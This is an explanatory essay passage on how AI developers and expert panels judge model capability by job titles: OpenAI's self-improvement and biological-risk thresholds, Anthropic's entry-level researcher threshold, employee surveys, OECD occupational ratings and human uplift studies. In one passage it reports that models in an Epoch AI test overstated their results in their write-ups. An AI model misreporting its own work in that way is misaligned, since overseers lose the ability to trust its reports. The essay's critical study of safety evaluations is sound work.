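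This kind of protection is most complete in mathematics. When a proof-checking program verifies every step, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came first or how strange they were, as long as people have stated the theorem correctly.

Checks fail if they are faulty, as Vaid's were, if they come too late, as with a deleted database, or if the reviewer defers to the machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A firm can estimate how much its own reviewers miss by adding mistakes typical of the model to the drafts they check. It can also ask reviewers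 to record their own view before they see the model's.

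## Rating by judgement: job titles in company thresholds and expert panels

Radiologists and law partners judge one scan or memo at a time, but AI companies also have to judge whether a whole system matches a kind of employee, which no exam or work sample settles. Some of their safety policies use a job title to define a worrying level of ability. If a company decides a model has reached that level, its policy calls for stronger safeguards, so the title matters more than a claim of "PhD-level" knowledge in an advertisement.

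### A mid-career research engineer

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The first version, from December 2023, instead had a broader category called model autonomy.

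This title describes the model's effect on other people's work. The model qualifies if researchers get as much done with it as they would with an engineer, even if it can't do everything an engineer does. Measuring that effect directly would mean comparing today's researchers with themselves in 2024, when they had weaker tools and less computing power.

OpenAI relies partly on tests of the model alone. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five such tests. One uses 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, below the company's indicative threshold for High. With only 41 bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it. Another test measures how much training time the model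 can save when training a small language model. The best human solution saves 72%.

The human references here are the people who fixed the original bugs and the author of a record solution. Their results don't show what a typical mid-career engineer would score, so someone still has to decide which scores match that job title. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. In July 2026 OpenAI rated all three models covered by its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) below High for self-improvement. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

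The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects mainly to the Critical level. A model reaches it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by cutting the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeping it there for several months. The post argues that both conditions would be met too late, that OpenAI never defines a generation precisely, and that the company certifies the result itself. OpenAI also ran all the self-improvement tests of GPT-6 Astra itself, while outside organisations tested the model's biological and hacking abilities.

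### An entry-level researcher

Anthropic chose a more junior title, and from October 2024 its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In March 2025 Anthropic separated this threshold from a higher one, for AI that would fit two years of progress into one, measured against the average pace of 2018 to 2024. A new version in February 2026 dropped the junior employee and instead described AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

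A threshold with a more senior job title isn't necessarily harder to reach. OpenAI's threshold compares a model to a mid-career engineer who assists a researcher, with the researcher directing and correcting the work. Anthropic's threshold required a model to fully replace a junior researcher, including in the parts of the job that a model does badly. A model could plausibly meet OpenAI's threshold first.

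Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a survey of 16 employees. None thought that three months of work on tools and set-up could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. In April the company asked 18 employees a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already such a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model.

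These employees use the model every day and know what new colleagues do, so they are better informed than almost any outsider. But they also work for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes. The samples are also tiny: if none of 16 people says yes, up to about 17% of all such employees might still do so. Follow-up conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but holding them only with those who said yes can only lower the count. Similarly, rechecking only the physics problems that a model failed can only raise its score.

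A simple model shows how far apart the companies' speed thresholds are. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of research work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do half the work to double the overall speed and four fifths to reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Staff who report that they code ten times faster may therefore be speeding up research by much less. Limited computing power would reduce the gain further.

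### A research intern by September 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was relying on its own metrics.

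Most of those metrics measure how much researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments, although the company's computing power had grown too. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a bug.

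Other evidence comes closer to the definition. Researchers are making fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for such questions. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them also generally rose between January and July, based on an AI classifier's labels for tasks whose outcome it could determine. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

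A system that needs help can still be an intern, since human interns need help too. The weak point is task length, because four to eight hours is shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. One success in many attempts could satisfy "can carry out", which is the same problem as with "can complete expert-level tasks".

The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra came about ten weeks after this announcement. OpenAI's intern label describes which tasks an agent can finish, while its mid-career label describes how much researchers gain from having the model, so the two ratings can't be read as a person's progress from intern to mid-career engineer.

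### Research tasks set by outsiders

Tests by other organisations give less favourable results, mostly because they require more than an intern's work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they had already seen the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

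The 15% doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Sol is worth 15% of a researcher, because the human method is one that succeeded and became known, and most engineers given the same budget would probably not have invented it. The result is also consistent with OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as below High. The overstated write-ups cast more doubt on the intern label, because a supervisor who can't trust an intern's account of an experiment has to check the experiment.

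Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had already answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the pattern fits the wording of the thresholds, because it supports a title containing "engineer" better than one containing "researcher".

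### The OECD's panels

In 2022 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried a more formal kind of judgement, asking computer scientists whether AI and robots could do tasks from exams that people take to enter an occupation. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman explain that experts had disagreed about literacy and numeracy tests because they didn't know how general a machine's ability was supposed to be. The project chose occupational exams because a practical task, such as designing a new lid for a container, is meaningful in itself, whether or not the machine could do anything else.

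OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 experts rated AI on 13 tasks from German vocational exams and American licensing and certification exams for six occupations, including nurse, cosmetologist and metalworker. The experts rated their confidence that AI could do each task as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then met online to discuss the results. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks, and was much higher for the written questions for dental assistants than for tasks that needed manual skill.

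The experts also differed widely from one another. Over the same 13 tasks, the most sceptical averaged 30% and the most confident 73%, with the other ten between 40% and 60%. The four robotics specialists tended to be more optimistic than the rest, though a group that small could differ by chance. On nine tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes or no, which the OECD counted as consensus. That is a low bar, because experts picking at random from the five options would have reached it on about four of the 13 tasks. Agreement on nine tasks is still more than chance would predict, but the panel had no majority on the remaining four.

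Part of the disagreement came from the task descriptions. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify the part, and some experts searched the internet to work out what the job involved. Others weren't sure whether to imagine a general-purpose system or an expensive machine built for that one task. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because they left out the difficult details.

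The OECD therefore changed the method. In September 2022 the experts watched videos of the tasks and rated nine of them again, this time by separate capabilities such as understanding language or fine motor skill. For each capability they chose the level AI had reached and the level a human worker needed, and the project counted how often AI met the requirement. The ratings for some tasks stayed much the same, while others changed. Many experts found the new scale more confusing than the old question, particularly its "human-level" benchmark, and often answered "don't know". They advised the OECD not to use the word "human" in the labels, and wanted it to specify whether "better" meant more accurate, faster or something else.

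Both panels met before ChatGPT appeared, so their verdicts on language tasks are long out of date, and the disagreement is more instructive. Company staff rate a particular model they have used, while the OECD's experts rated whatever they believed current techniques could do. The experts had less to gain from the answer, but they also had much less evidence to base it on.

### When the rank belongs to the user

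Some thresholds use a rank to describe the person the AI might help, rather than the AI itself. OpenAI's High level for biological risk concerns a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert trying to create a new one. A model can cross the High threshold without matching any professional if it catches enough of the novice's mistakes. A model can also match professionals on exams but give users very little help. In the British experiment on medical advice, the chatbots did well on their own, but the people who used them did no better than the control group.

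The relevant quantity is the difference

*P*(success with AI) − *P*(success without AI)

for people of the stated level. Researchers estimate it by randomly giving some participants access to a model and comparing them with the rest, in what they call a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, asked 53 people who had run such studies for an interview, and 16 agreed. Their 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If a study of 110 people splits them into two equal groups and about half of each group succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss a rise from 20% to 30%, which would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous.

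The interviewees described problems that larger samples would not solve. Developers may update a model halfway through a study. People in the control group can often use a similar model on their phones, which makes the measured difference too small. Participants also vary in how well they use AI, and they improve over time. Decision-makers, however, usually want to know what people will be able to do some years after release. One interviewee who studied hacking doubted that the laboratory tasks resembled real networks closely enough. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and three of the studies will probably never be published for commercial or security reasons, so the most consequential trials may be especially hard to learn about.

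OpenAI also uses tests of the model alone for the Critical biological level. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.60, on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that setting such a threshold is difficult. The judges who set the pass mark of a medical exam also imagine a borderline candidate, but they have taught and examined many real ones, whereas nobody has yet seen a model that is only just dangerous enough to count as Critical.

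### Why companies use titles anyway

One advantage of defining a threshold by job title is that it can outlast any particular test. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level in hacking because models now score near the maximum. On one of the replacements, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting tested, and OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had learned about old vulnerabilities in training. A policy that demanded new safeguards at "90% on this benchmark" would need rewriting every few months. "A mid-career engineer for every researcher" keeps its meaning when the tests change, and a board member or regulator can understand what is at stake without knowing the tests.

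That flexibility also lets the company choose which evidence counts. There is no agreed test for a job title, so outsiders can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic applied one wrongly. A job also combines several kinds of work. When OpenAI sorted its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the output. A mid-career engineer does some of all six, so it is unclear whether the title fits a model that is excellent at building but poor at deciding. Jobs also change as agents take over routine tasks and people spend more of their time on the rest, so an entry-level researcher hired in 2026 may do quite different work from one hired in 2024.

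The LessWrong post proposes replacing OpenAI's Critical level with a threshold measured by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Companies would stop when a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert two months. This threshold is much harder to reinterpret than a job title. But evaluators would need a collection of two-month tasks with reliable data on how long they take humans, and the longest hacking task in the AI Security Institute's set takes 12 hours.
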